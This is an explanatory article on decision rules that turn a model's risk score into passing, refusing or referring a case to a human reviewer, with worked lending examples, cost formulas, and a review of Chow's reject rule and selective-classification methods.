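# Three-level machine recommendations: when to pass, refuse or refer a case to a person

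## One risk score, two kinds of mistake, and three possible outcomes

A three-level recommendation turns a machine's estimate of risk into one of three outcomes: approve the case, refuse it, or refer it to a person. Lenders, courts, hospitals and online platforms have more cases than people can examine closely, and they have statistical models that estimate how likely each case is to go wrong. They need a rule for turning those estimates into actions. The simplest rule uses a single cut-off to decide every case. A rule with two cut-offs leaves a band in the middle, and people mostly disagree about what should happen to the cases in that band, or whether to have it at all.

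A lender might receive a thousand loan applications a day. For each one, a model produces a risk score, p, its estimate of the probability that the case is "bad", which for a loan means that the borrower will default. The lender can pass the application (approve it automatically), refuse it (turn it down automatically) or refer it to a reviewer, a loan officer who reads the file and decides. A two-level rule has one threshold and passes cases that score below it and refuses those above. A three-level rule has a lower and an upper threshold and refers cases in the middle band between them.

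Automation on this scale is now common. Upstart, an American company whose models assess borrowers for other lenders, said in 2026 that more than 90% of its loans involve no human intervention on its part. That figure covers only loans made, so it doesn't show how many refusals were automatic.

### What the score has to mean

Threshold calculations work only if the score behaves like a probability. Scores are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that one in five applicants with a score of 0.2 defaults. Calibration is different from the ability to tell applicants apart. If 5% of all applicants default, a model that gave everyone a score of 0.05 would be perfectly calibrated but useless for distinguishing between them.

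A model can also have the opposite fault and rank cases well while giving unreliable probabilities. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) discusses naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats the attributes of a case as independent of one another within each class. The classifier's scores tend to cluster near 0 and 1, but it usually puts cases in the right order. A lender with such a model can tell which applicants are riskier, but can't read a default rate off the score. *To do or not to do* (2021), a paper on cost-sensitive decisions, states that ranking is not enough and that any threshold based on costs requires calibrated probabilities.

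When costs are fixed, a lender's scores need to be calibrated only at the threshold, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out, because the order of the cases is enough above and below it. A three-level rule has two thresholds, so its scores need to be calibrated at both. Calibration over the whole range is useful when costs or the mix of applicants change, because the lender can then move the thresholds without changing the model.

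Elkan gives a formula for correcting a score when the overall rate of bad cases changes. Suppose the model learned from years in which 5% of applicants defaulted, and the rate has since risen to 10%. The formula corrects an applicant's score of 0.06 to about 0.12. It assumes that defaulters still look like earlier defaulters, and likewise for those who repay. That may well be false in a recession, so the correction is a first approximation.

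### Two mistakes and one threshold

The lender can make two kinds of mistake. A false pass approves a bad case, at cost b, and a false refusal turns down a good one, at cost a. For most lenders b is larger, because a default can lose the principal, while a false refusal loses only the profit on one loan.

Now consider an applicant with score p. Passing the application is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × b. Refusing is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × a. Refusal is the cheaper action when

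(1 − p) × a < p × b, which rearranges to p > a / (a + b).

Under this one-threshold rule, a = 1 and b = 9 give a threshold of 1/10, so the lender refuses everyone with a score above 0.1. If the other mistake costs more, the same formula gives a much higher threshold. *Classifier Calibration*, a 2021 survey, works through a case in which a false positive costs four times as much as a false negative, and the threshold is 0.8. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so multiplying both by ten doesn't change it.

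Under this rule, the lender refuses an applicant with a score of 0.2, who would repay four times out of five, and many people find that harsh. Elkan notes that it can likewise be rational to block a large credit card transaction that is most likely legitimate. People can overlook this issue because software often uses a threshold of 0.5 unless somebody changes it. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a tutorial for the widely used programming library scikit-learn, describes that default as most likely wrong for the task at hand. At 0.5, the lender would pass an applicant with a score of 0.4 at an expected cost of 3.6, when refusing would have an expected cost of 0.6.

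Choosing values for a and b is harder than it looks from the algebra. The tutorial uses a well-known set of German credit records, which comes with a cost of 5 for approving a bad borrower, 1 for refusing a good one and 0 for either correct decision. Elkan thinks these costs are incoherent because refusing a loan leaves the bank's cash unchanged whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both kinds of refusal should have the same cost. He compares two groups of four customers. In the first, all four get loans and repay them, and the bank gains 4. The second has one customer of each kind (good and approved, good and refused, bad and approved, bad and refused), and the bank loses 4. The true difference between the groups is 8, but the published costs give a difference of 6.

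This confusion doesn't change the threshold, which is 1/6 under either accounting, because passing is still better by 1 for a good borrower and refusing is still better by 5 for a bad one. But it does distort comparisons between different pools of applicants, such as this year's and last year's. It is therefore safest to read a and b as differences, where a is how much better off the lender would have been passing a good case, and b is how much better off it would have been refusing a bad one.

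Costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's card example, refusing a legitimate purchase costs the bank $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20. Approving a legitimate purchase earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 purchase once the probability of fraud passes about 0.15, and a $1,000 purchase once it passes about 0.04.

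The value of *a* is also hard to estimate because lenders see defaults but never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, make a similar point about bail. A judge who jails a harmless defendant may escape scrutiny because no one observes how that person would have behaved if released. An institution that estimates *a* from complaints and visible losses will probably set it too low, and therefore set its threshold too low as well.

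### Why a third outcome is tempting at the threshold

The one-threshold rule picks whichever of two actions has the lower expected loss, but that loss can still be high. With a = 1 and b = 9, the expected losses are as follows.

| Risk score p | Expected cost of passing | Expected cost of refusing | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.98 | Pass |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.95 | Pass |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Either |
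| 0.20 | 1.80 | 0.80 | Refuse |
| 0.50 | 4.50 | 0.50 | Refuse |
| 0.90 | 8.10 | 0.10 | Refuse |

Under the best two-level rule, the lender's expected loss on a case is the smaller of the two expected costs. Below the threshold this is p × b, which rises with p, and above it this is (1 − p) × a, which falls as p rises. The loss therefore peaks at the threshold, where it equals ab / (a + b), or 0.9 in this example.

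Suppose a good loan earns $1,000, a default loses $9,000, and a hundred applicants each have a score of 0.1. If the lender passes them all, ten default and it takes an avoidable loss of $90,000. If it refuses them all, it turns away ninety good borrowers and forgoes $90,000 in profit. The two options are equally bad. A reviewer who could tell the ten from the ninety without error would be worth up to $900 a file. Among applicants with a score of 0.01, the same reviewer would be worth $90 a file.

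Standard cost-sensitive methods assign every case to one class or the other, and *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) lists the lack of an option to abstain among their weaknesses. A third outcome might fill this gap.

Murić and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, treat the case where both mistakes cost the same. The value of a review is then the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is greatest at 0.5, the score at which the machine is most unsure which class the case belongs to. When the costs differ, a review is no longer most valuable at that score. The lender's model is far less sure about an applicant at 0.5 than about one at 0.1, but refusing the applicant at 0.5 has an expected cost of only $500.

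The figure of $900 assumes a perfect reviewer, as Murić and Minton do, but real loan officers also misjudge people. The risk score contains no information about whether someone else could judge the case better. The height of the peak also doesn't depend on how many cases are near it. In their work on matching database records, Murić and Minton found that most scores were close to 0 or 1. But a lender with a threshold of 0.1 may have a large share of its applicants near it, and reviewing them all would be a lot of work.

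### Three designs that look alike

"Three levels" can describe quite different arrangements, and evidence about one of them often gets quoted in support of another.

In the arrangement that Murić and Minton study, the machine decides the cases in the outer bands and a person decides those in the middle. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures American home loans, uses a version with no automatic refusal. It requires lenders to run most applications through a scoring algorithm that returns either "Accept" or "Refer". According to HUD's *TOTAL Scorecard* page, "Accept" means that the agency will insure the loan without a manual underwriting review, apart from some listed exceptions, and "Refer" sends the loan to a human underwriter. The lender may not accept or deny a loan on the algorithm's assessment alone.

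In other systems, a person decides every case and the three levels are advice. The loan officer would see "pass", "refuse" or a neutral message on each file and then decide. Courts use risk scores this way. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received risk scores and a recommendation on arrested people only when the case number was even. The judge was free to accept, modify or ignore the recommendation. In the first 1,891 cases, providing it had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. This suggests that even an accurate score can have little effect on outcomes when a person makes the decision. McLaughlin and Spiess show that the best cut-off for giving advice generally differs from the best cut-off for deciding, so a lender cannot simply use the same threshold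 for both.

The machine can also simply abstain, which means it declines to answer and nobody has to take over. For example, a website that offers instant loan quotes could give some visitors no quote. Content moderation has something similar. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a filter, built by Alibaba's Qwen team, that labels the text going into and coming out of chatbots as "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". "Controversial" covers content whose harmfulness depends on context or on whose policy applies. No reviewer has to look at it. A strict mode counts it as unsafe and a loose mode counts it as safe, so the three levels become two. Neither mode is always better. On one set of test prompts, the largest version scored 82.8 in loose mode and 68.9 in strict mode, on a scale that combines missed cases with false alarms. On another set, it scored 76.0 in loose mode and 91.4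 in strict mode.

Errors are counted differently in each arrangement. Suppose the lender's machine decides 800 of the day's 1,000 applications and gets 16 wrong. If it abstains on the other 200, its error rate is 2%, because the unanswered cases aren't counted. If a loan officer decides those 200 and gets 30 wrong, the error rate of the whole process is 4.6%. Both figures are correct, but only the second covers everyone who applied. When a person decides all 1,000 with the machine's advice, the machine has no error rate of this kind, and we can only count the person's mistakes with and without the advice.

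### "Safe", "risky" and "delegate"

In the economics of machine advice, "safe" and "risky" describe actions rather than people, which can confuse readers from other disciplines. For McLaughlin and Spiess, a "safe" recommendation to a judge means jailing the defendant, and a "risky" one means release. In lending, "safe" would mean refusing the loan, so applicants with high risk scores would get the "safe" recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess use the same threshold, a / (a + b), written in other symbols.

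Imai and colleagues, writing about the same kind of hearing, use "safe" and "risky" to describe people. Their "safe" cases are arrestees who would commit no new offence whatever the judge decided. "Risky" cases would offend either way, and "preventable" cases would offend only if released. A "safe" defendant in their paper is therefore someone to release, while a "safe" recommendation in the other paper is to detain the defendant. The Qwen filter uses "safe" in its everyday sense, to describe the content. Using "pass" and "refuse" for actions and "good" and "bad" for cases avoids this confusion.

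"Delegate" is nearly as ambiguous. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) describes a decision-maker who either acts on an algorithm's prediction or delegates to a human agent with private information (facts about the case that the algorithm lacks). In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025), a person delegates to a machine. Referring a case always means sending it from the machine to a person.

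### Four views of the middle band

The simplest proposal is to refer uncertain cases, those close enough to the threshold that the expected loss from an automatic decision exceeds the cost of a review. A rival proposal is to refer the cases that a person would handle better than the machine, since a loan officer may also struggle with a file for which the model's prediction is uncertain. Others would leave every decision to a person and use the three levels only as advice, with the neutral level meaning that the machine makes no recommendation. Some would keep two levels because they think a middle band adds cost and delay without improving decisions enough to justify them.

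## First view: refer the cases the machine is unsure about

The idea of handing uncertain cases to a person comes from machines that read cheques. The engineer C. K. Chow set it out in two papers, both reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). He wrote the first, *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957), while working for the Burroughs Corporation on the automatic reading of numerals in magnetic ink. A magnetic head turned each character into an electrical signal, but worn print or equipment noise could make one numeral's signal look like another's. Chow therefore allowed the machine to "reject" a character, that is, decline to read it. In his second paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), rejected characters go to a rescan or to manual inspection, so his "reject" is a referral rather than a refusal.

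Chow gave every outcome a penalty, which was highest for misreading a character, lower for rejecting it and lowest for reading it correctly. Some misreadings could have higher penalties than others, since taking a four for an asterisk may do less harm than taking it for a nine. When all misreadings have the same penalty, the best rule is to find the most probable character and reject the case if that probability is below 1 − t, where t is the penalty for a reject on a scale from 0 for a correct reading to 1 for a misreading. If t is 0.1, the machine reads a character only when its best guess has a probability of at least 90%, and it misreads at most a tenth of the characters it reads.

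Doctors who suspect a disease have a similar choice: they can withhold treatment, treat at once, or order a test and let the result decide. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two probabilities of disease that separate these options. Below the "testing threshold" the doctor should withhold treatment, above the "test-treatment threshold" the doctor should treat without testing, and a test is worth doing only in between. Both thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test and on the benefits and risks of the treatment. Chow's rule uses a single number for the cost of a reject and does not account for how well the manual inspection goes, whereas Pauker and Kassirer allow for a test that can be wrong, as a loan officer can.

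Their model extends an older one with a single threshold. *The threshold model revisited* describes the older model as a comparison of four outcomes, which depend on whether the patient has the disease and whether they get the treatment. These match the four kinds of customer in lending (good or bad, approved or refused), where refusing a customer corresponds to treating a patient.

The computer scientist Yiyu Yao reached the same structure from rough set theory, which deals with sets where the available information can't always determine whether an object belongs. Yao's *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)* describes three regions: one for acceptance, one for rejection, and a boundary region for abstaining or deferring the decision. Two thresholds represent how many wrong acceptances and wrong rejections the decision-maker will tolerate, and both follow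 from how bad each outcome would be. The theory doesn't require a person to take over the boundary cases, since deferring may just mean waiting for more information.

### What a review costs and what it saves

To apply this to the lender, suppose that a reviewer costs r per case, refuses a share e of the good cases and passes a share m of the bad ones. An applicant with risk score p is good with probability 1 − p and bad with probability p, so the expected cost of a referral is

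r + (1 − p)ea + pmb.

The first term is the reviewer's time, the second is the expected loss from false refusals, and the third is the expected loss from false passes. The expected loss is still pb for passing the applicant automatically and (1 − p)a for refusing automatically.

Referral is cheaper than passing when

r + (1 − p)ea + pmb < pb, which rearranges to p > (r + ea) / (ea + (1 − m)b).

Referral is cheaper than refusing when

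r + (1 − p)ea + pmb < (1 − p)a, which rearranges to p < ((1 − e)a − r) / ((1 − e)a + mb).

These are the lower and upper edges of the middle band. For the lender from before, a = 1 and b = 9, where one unit is the $1,000 that a good loan earns. Its loan officer costs $200 a file (r = 0.2), turns down one good applicant in ten (e = 0.1) and lets through one bad applicant in five (m = 0.2). The lower edge is 0.3/7.3, or about 0.041, and the upper edge is 0.7/2.7, or about 0.259.

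| Risk score p | Cheaper automatic decision and its cost | Cost of referral | Saving from referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Pass, 0.18 | 0.33 | −0.15 |
| 0.06 | Pass, 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 0.10 | Either, 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 0.20 | Refuse, 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 0.30 | Refuse, 0.70 | 0.81 | −0.11 |
| 0.50 | Refuse, 0.50 | 1.15 | −0.65 |

Review saves the most at the two-level threshold of 0.1, where it cuts the expected loss by $430 a file. At 0.5, where the prediction is most uncertain, review more than doubles the expected loss. Half the applicants with that score default, the officer passes a fifth of those, and each one passed costs $9,000. That comes to $900 a file before counting the officer's time, while refusing all the applicants with that score costs $500 a file.

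With a perfect reviewer at the same price, the band would run from 0.022 to 0.8. The officer's mistakes move the lower edge only slightly but bring the upper edge down to 0.259. In general, a lender whose costly mistake is the false pass should be careful about sending high-risk applicants to its reviewers, because an occasional lapse costs the most with those applicants.

Even if review were free (r = 0), this officer's band would run from 0.014 to 0.333, so the lender should still refuse an applicant with a 0.5 probability of default without asking the officer. The officer approves 90% of good applicants and 20% of bad ones, so an approval would lower this applicant's probability of default to about 0.18. That is still above the threshold of 0.1, so refusing would still be cheaper.

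*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* derives the medical thresholds by adjusting the single treatment threshold by the test's likelihood ratios, which measure how many times as often a result occurs in people with the disease as in people without it. In the lending example, the officer refuses bad applicants eight times as often as good ones and approves them about 0.22 times as often. The odds of default at the single threshold are 1 to 9. Dividing them by 8 gives odds of 1 to 72, and dividing them by 0.22 gives odds of about 1 to 2. These odds correspond to the same probabilities as before, 0.014 and 0.333.

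The balance between e and m also affects where the band lies. A stricter officer who turns down 30% of good applicants but passes only 5% of bad ones would have a band from about 0.056 to 0.435 at the same price. This officer loses more good loans, so the score must be higher to justify a referral. But their approval is strong evidence that an applicant is good, so it is worth showing them applicants whom the more lenient officer should never see.

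### When the band exists at all

As review becomes more expensive, the two edges move towards each other and meet at the two-level threshold, a / (a + b). At that score, passing and refusing both cost ab / (a + b), and referral costs r + (e + m) × ab / (a + b). Referral is therefore worthwhile there when

r < (1 − e − m) × ab / (a + b).

This condition determines whether there is a referral band at all. The advantage of referral over passing grows as p rises towards the threshold, and its advantage over refusing shrinks as p rises further. The saving from referral is therefore greatest at the threshold, so if a review isn't worthwhile there, it isn't worthwhile at any other score.

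The quantity 1 − e − m is the share of bad cases the reviewer refuses minus the share of good cases the reviewer refuses. The loan officer refuses 80% of bad applicants and 10% of good ones, a difference of 0.7. Multiplying this by the peak loss of 0.9 gives 0.63, so the officer's review is worth at most $630 a file, compared with $900 for a perfect reviewer.

The most a review can be worth, ab / (a + b), is always less than the cost of the cheaper mistake. Even if a default cost the lender $99,000, a perfect review of a loan that would earn $1,000 would be worth at most $990, because the lender can always avoid the default by refusing. When one mistake is very expensive but the safe action is cheap, the high stakes mostly justify a lower threshold rather than an expensive review.

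Three levels can collapse into two in several ways, most simply when review costs too much. At $700 a file, the formulas give a lower edge of 0.110 and an upper edge of 0.074. No score can be both above 0.110 and below 0.074, so the lender should go back to a single threshold of 0.1.

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* calculates a break-even review cost for a whole caseload. At this cost, deferring every case the method can't narrow to exactly one label is as expensive on average as using a well-chosen single threshold. The average can hide referrals that lose money. For example, if a lender refers equal numbers of applicants with scores of 0.02 and 0.10, it saves about $140 a file overall, but it loses about $150 on every applicant at 0.02 and would do better to pass them automatically.

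A weak reviewer has the same effect as an expensive one. When e + m = 1, the reviewer refuses good and bad applicants at the same rate, so even a free review is useless. The band can disappear even when the reviewer is somewhat better than chance. For example, a review by an officer with e = 0.35 and m = 0.45 is worth at most $180, which is less than the $200 it costs.

Setting a band also doesn't guarantee that all three outcomes will occur. If no applicant scores above 0.259, the machine never refuses, and if no applicant scores below 0.041, it never passes. If the model separates applicants so well that nobody scores between these edges, the machine refers no one to the officer. If the model gives all applicants the same score of 0.05, they all fall in the band, and the lender is paying for a machine that refers every case to the officer.

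### Chow's rule as a special case

If both kinds of mistake cost 1 and the reviewer is perfect, the band's edges are r and 1 − r. If a review costs a tenth as much as a mistake, the machine refers everyone between 0.1 and 0.9. The band disappears once r reaches 1/2. Similarly, Chow noted that with two classes his rule never rejects when t is above 1/2, because the more probable class always has a probability of at least 1/2.

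When errors have unequal costs, "unsure" has to mean unsure which action costs less. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study in environmental monitoring, gives an example where a missed case costs 100, a false alarm costs 3 and a perfect review costs 1. The rule refers a case that the machine would call negative if the chance of error is above 0.01, and a case that it would call positive if the chance of error is above 0.333. In terms of risk scores, it refers cases between 0.01 and about 0.667. A case with a score of 0.02 is 98% likely to be harmless, but with these costs a person should still review it.

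Some machines have only one automatic action, and then only one edge is left. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) considers software that reads entries from financial documents and either accepts its own reading or sends it for checking. If the reading is correct with probability q, an error costs L, a check costs c and a checked entry still has a probability r_H of being wrong, then a check is worthwhile when

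q < 1 − r_H − c/L.

Suppose checks cost $2 and leave 1% of entries wrong. If misreading a payment amount would cost $500, the amount needs a check unless the software is about 98.6% sure of it. If misreading a reference line would cost $5, the line needs a check only when the software is less than 59% sure. A single confidence threshold for every entry on a page would be wrong for most of them, although it is the easiest to configure.

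The lender could likewise vary the price of a referral with the size of the loan. A review costs about the same for a $2,000 loan as for a $200,000 one, while a and b grow with the amount. Relative to a and b, r is much smaller for the large loan, so its band should be wider. The right rule may well have two levels for small loans and three for large ones.

### A fixed number of reviews

So far we have assumed that the lender can buy as many reviews as it wants at $200 each. In practice, its loan officers can read only a limited number of files a day. Chow studied a version of this problem in 1957, in which the machine may reject a fixed share of characters and must make as few errors as possible. The solution has the same form as before, but the threshold depends on the permitted share of rejects instead of the cost of each one.

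The lender should likewise rank applicants by how much a review would save and refer them from the top of the list until the officers can take no more. This is equivalent to raising r until the band contains only as many applicants as the officers can handle.

| Cost of a review, r | Band with this loan officer | Band with a perfect reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.014 to 0.333 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.041 to 0.259 | 0.022 to 0.8 |
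| 0.4 | 0.068 to 0.185 | 0.044 to 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.096 to 0.111 | 0.067 to 0.4 |
| 0.7 | No band | 0.078 to 0.3 |

Suppose 300 of the day's 1,000 applicants score between 0.041 and 0.259, but the officers have time to review only 120, and 120 applicants score between 0.068 and 0.185. The lender should refer those 120, as if a review cost $400. The extra $200 is what it loses by not having time for one more file, so it would gain from any additional review it could get for less than $400 in total. If the officers worked through the 300 files in order of arrival, they would review some applicants near 0.041 or 0.259, for whom a review saves almost nothing, and miss some near 0.1, for whom it saves $430.

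Narrowing the band doesn't always reduce referrals gradually, because many cases can have the same score. In one of Chow's examples, three-eighths of all patterns are ambiguous, and each of these has the same one-in-three chance of being misread. The machine can either read every pattern and get an eighth wrong, or reject all the ambiguous ones and get none wrong. No threshold gives a result in between, so an operator with time for only some of the rejects would have to choose among them at random. Lenders that use coarse scores, with a few dozen possible values, have the same problem at the edges of their bands.

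### How much review is enough

Murić and Minton study the budgeted rule by simulation. The user chooses an objective and the largest number of reviews allowed, and the procedure returns the pair of thresholds that best meets the objective within that limit. In their field, record matching, a "positive" is a pair of records that refer to the same thing. They mostly judge results by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of accepted pairs that are true matches) with recall (the share of true matches that the process accepts).

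The formal statement of their method has a different objective, the number of true matches accepted. Taken literally, this would make it best to accept every pair without review, because the objective doesn't penalise false matches. Murić and Minton mention in a footnote that the total number of correct decisions could be used instead. The F1 results aren't affected, because F1 does penalise false matches. But the problem shows how easily a review budget calculation can go wrong if it leaves out one of the two kinds of mistake.

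The simulations drew 10,000 scores at a time from distributions with two humps, one near 0 and one near 1. They tested 30 values for each threshold and repeated every combination 100 times. When the humps were equal in size and the budget allowed review of 20% of cases, the best F1 was about 0.93. More review raised F1 further, but with diminishing gains. Precision rose sharply with a small amount of review and then levelled off, while recall improved more gradually.

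The returns to review diminish gradually in the balanced simulation. The shape of the two humps implies that a single cut-off at 0.5 would get about 12% of cases wrong. Perfect review of the tenth of cases closest to 0.5 would reduce this to about 9%, and review of the next tenth would reduce it to about 7%. The second batch of reviews thus removes roughly 70% as many errors as the first, and a little review does not capture most of the benefit in this simulation.

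Chow had proved the general result in 1970. At any point on the curve, rejecting slightly more cases removes t errors per extra case rejected, where t is the chance that the machine would have got the marginal case wrong. Since the machine rejects the most doubtful cases first, t never rises as it rejects more. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* proves a similar result for unequal costs. As the budget grows, the lowest achievable cost never rises, and each addition to the budget reduces it by no more than the one before.

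Murić and Minton also tried humps of unequal size. Reaching a high F1 took little review when most scores were near 1 and much more when most were near 0. They attribute this to the machine being less confident in the second situation, but it is equally confident in both if the two distributions are mirror images, as their example weights (70% and 30%, or the reverse) imply. The difference comes from F1, which doesn't count correctly rejected pairs, so a given number of mistakes lowers it more when true matches are rare. Both situations would need the same amount of review to reach a given share of correct decisions. A lender that counts both kinds of mistake in dollars shouldn't rely on the F1 curves to decide how many loan officers to hire.

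Murić and Minton then applied the procedure to scores from their own record-matching system. F1 was above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs going to review, and it approached 0.99 with under 5%. These figures are much better than in any of the simulations because the real system gave extreme scores to nearly all pairs. However, they did not have the correct answers for this batch. They calculated F1 by assuming that the scores were calibrated, so a system that was wrongly confident would have produced equally high figures.

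Chow used the same shortcut. He showed that an operator can calculate the error rate from how the reject rate changes with t, which avoids the slow and expensive work of checking the machine's readings. He also noted that if someone does check the readings and the measured error curve differs from the calculated one, the probabilities behind the calculation are wrong and the model needs revision. Lenders can make this comparison only for the loans they grant.

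The assumption of a perfect reviewer matters more to a lender than it may to someone matching records. Murić and Minton adopted it to isolate the effects of the thresholds and the distribution of scores. They describe the extension to imperfect reviewers as straightforward, but it changes the advice. With a perfect reviewer whose time is already paid for, more review never hurts, and the lender only has to decide when the gains are too small to bother with. With the fallible loan officer in the example, reviewing applicants outside the band from 0.014 to 0.333 makes decisions worse even when the review is free, so a lender with spare capacity should leave some of it unused.

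### One error rate for every case

The calculation treats e and m as constants. It assumes that the officer turns down 10% of good applicants and passes 20% of bad ones whether their scores are 0.02, 0.1 or 0.5. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* also assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to be wrong about good and bad cases. With constant error rates, the lender can identify the right cases to refer from the risk score alone. The method needs only two thresholds and a few averages, so any lender with a calibrated model could apply it within a day.

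However, the officer's average error rates on ordinary files may be a poor guide to the files in the band. An applicant with a steady income and an unusual debt may be hard for both the model and the officer to judge. Suppose that on files with scores near 0.1 the officer turns down 30% of good applicants and passes 50% of bad ones, but does much better on the easy files that make up most of the average. A referral at 0.1 then costs $920, slightly more than the $900 for passing or refusing automatically. With average error rates, the formula gave a saving of $430 at the same score.

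*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* acknowledges that a practical model may have to allow for differences in reviewers' skill, correlated errors and queue delays. Correlated errors are the most serious problem for this view because they don't show up in the risk score. The rule treats two applicants with a score of 0.1 the same way, even if the officer could settle one case by phoning an employer and could only guess about the other.

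## Selective prediction and abstention: setting the thresholds from data

The formulas for the middle band require numerical values for the harm from each mistake, the burden of each review and the reviewer's error rates. Many institutions can't supply these numbers but can say how many wrong decisions they would tolerate. Research on selective prediction starts from such a target and uses past cases with known outcomes to find a threshold that meets it.

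### Coverage and selective risk

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define a selective classifier as a predictor with a rule for when to use its answer. Coverage is the share of cases the machine answers. Selective risk is its average loss on those cases, which is its error rate if all mistakes count the same. In most systems the rule is a cut-off on a confidence score. Raising the cut-off lowers coverage, and also lowers selective risk if more confident answers are more often right.

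Suppose the lender tests its machine on 1,000 past applications with known outcomes, starting with the ones where the machine is most confident.

| Applications decided | Coverage | Wrong decisions | Selective risk | Error rate among applications added since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 40% | 2 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 600 | 60% | 6 | 1.0% | 2% |
| 800 | 80% | 16 | 2.0% | 5% |
| 900 | 90% | 36 | 4.0% | 20% |
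| 1,000 | 100% | 70 | 7.0% | 34% |

The second and fourth columns trace the risk-coverage curve. A lender that tolerates a 4% error rate would let the machine decide 900 applications, even though the machine gets a fifth of the last hundred wrong, because the easy cases bring down the average. Chow's rule depends on the marginal case instead, so a 4% limit on average error allows much worse individual decisions than a Chow penalty of 0.04.

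In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compare such curves with the curve a perfect ranking would produce. The lender's machine is right for 930 of the 1,000 applicants, so a perfect ranking would put those first and produce no errors up to 93% coverage. The machine's actual error rate at 80% coverage is 2%. Rabanser and Papernot trace gaps like this to outcomes that nobody could predict from the data, a model that is too weak, scores that put cases in the wrong order, too few test cases, and practical problems such as a change in the population.

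They also show that recalibration does little to close the gap, because it rescales the scores but mostly keeps their order. With two outcomes it can change the order slightly, such as whether an applicant scored 0.1 ranks ahead of or behind one scored 0.95. But a lender that wants a much better curve needs a better model or more information about its applicants.

El-Yaniv and Wiener also showed that a machine can answer some cases without ever being wrong if the true rule is on a finite list of candidates. The machine answers only when all the candidates that fit the past cases agree, and its coverage approaches 100% as cases accumulate. For infinite families of rules, such as all straight-line boundaries, a machine that is never wrong would have to abstain on every case for some populations. The theory does not cover loans, because one borrower may repay while another with an identical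 file defaults.

### Choosing a threshold on held-out cases

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) separates two versions of the problem. A lender can fix the coverage and look for the lowest risk, or set a maximum risk and look for the largest coverage. Fixing the coverage is easy. To have the machine decide 80% of applications, the lender sets the cut-off at the 20th percentile of the confidence scores for a sample of cases held out from training.

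Fixing the risk is harder, because the lender may have been lucky with its sample. In the table, 16 wrong decisions out of 800 make 2%, but the true rate could well be 3%. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, gave a procedure that allows for luck:

1. Choose a target error rate and an acceptable probability δ of missing it.
2. Sort the held-out cases by confidence and put the threshold in the middle of the list.
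3. Count the n cases above the threshold and the k wrong answers among them.
4. Find the error rate u at which k or fewer wrong answers would be very unlikely.
5. If u is below the target, lower the threshold to admit more cases. Otherwise, raise it. Then go back to step 3, halving the range each time.

In step 4, u is the solution of

Σ (n choose j) × u^j × (1 − u)^(n − j) = δ/s, summing over j from 0 to k,

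where s is the number of thresholds the search will try. The left side is the probability of seeing at most k errors if the true rate were u. Dividing δ by s is necessary because each additional threshold is another chance to be fooled.

With 1,000 held-out cases, the search tries ten thresholds, so a lender that accepts a 5% overall chance of failure allows 0.5% for each. The upper bound on the error rate is then about 6.0% for 36 errors in 900 cases and about 3.7% for 16 errors in 800. With a target of 4%, the lender would decide slightly more than 800 applications automatically instead of 900.

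The 2 errors in 400 are an observed rate of 0.5%, but the bound is about 2.3%. No row in the table supports a guarantee of 2%, so a lender with that target needs more past cases. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) states more generally that, with n answered cases, the probability that the measured risk is off by more than ε is at most 2 × exp(−2nε²). For an error of five percentage points, this limit is about 1.3% with 1,000 answered cases and 74% with 200, which is too high to be useful. Low coverage leaves fewer answered cases, so estimates are least reliable there, even though the machine usually looks most accurate.

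Geifman and El-Yaniv tested their procedure on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Their network classified about 93.5% of the images correctly. They used roughly 5,000 images to set the threshold and accepted a 0.1% chance that the true error rate on answered images would exceed the target. With a target of 1%, the network answered 78.6% of a fresh set of images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it answered 96.0% and got 4.86% of those wrong.

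The procedure needs a score that ranks cases well, but the score doesn't have to be calibrated, so this requirement is easier to meet than those of the cost formulas. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) restates the procedure for the automatic labelling of data. It describes the result as the largest threshold that meets the target, but taken literally that would minimise coverage, so the lender wants the smallest threshold that meets it.

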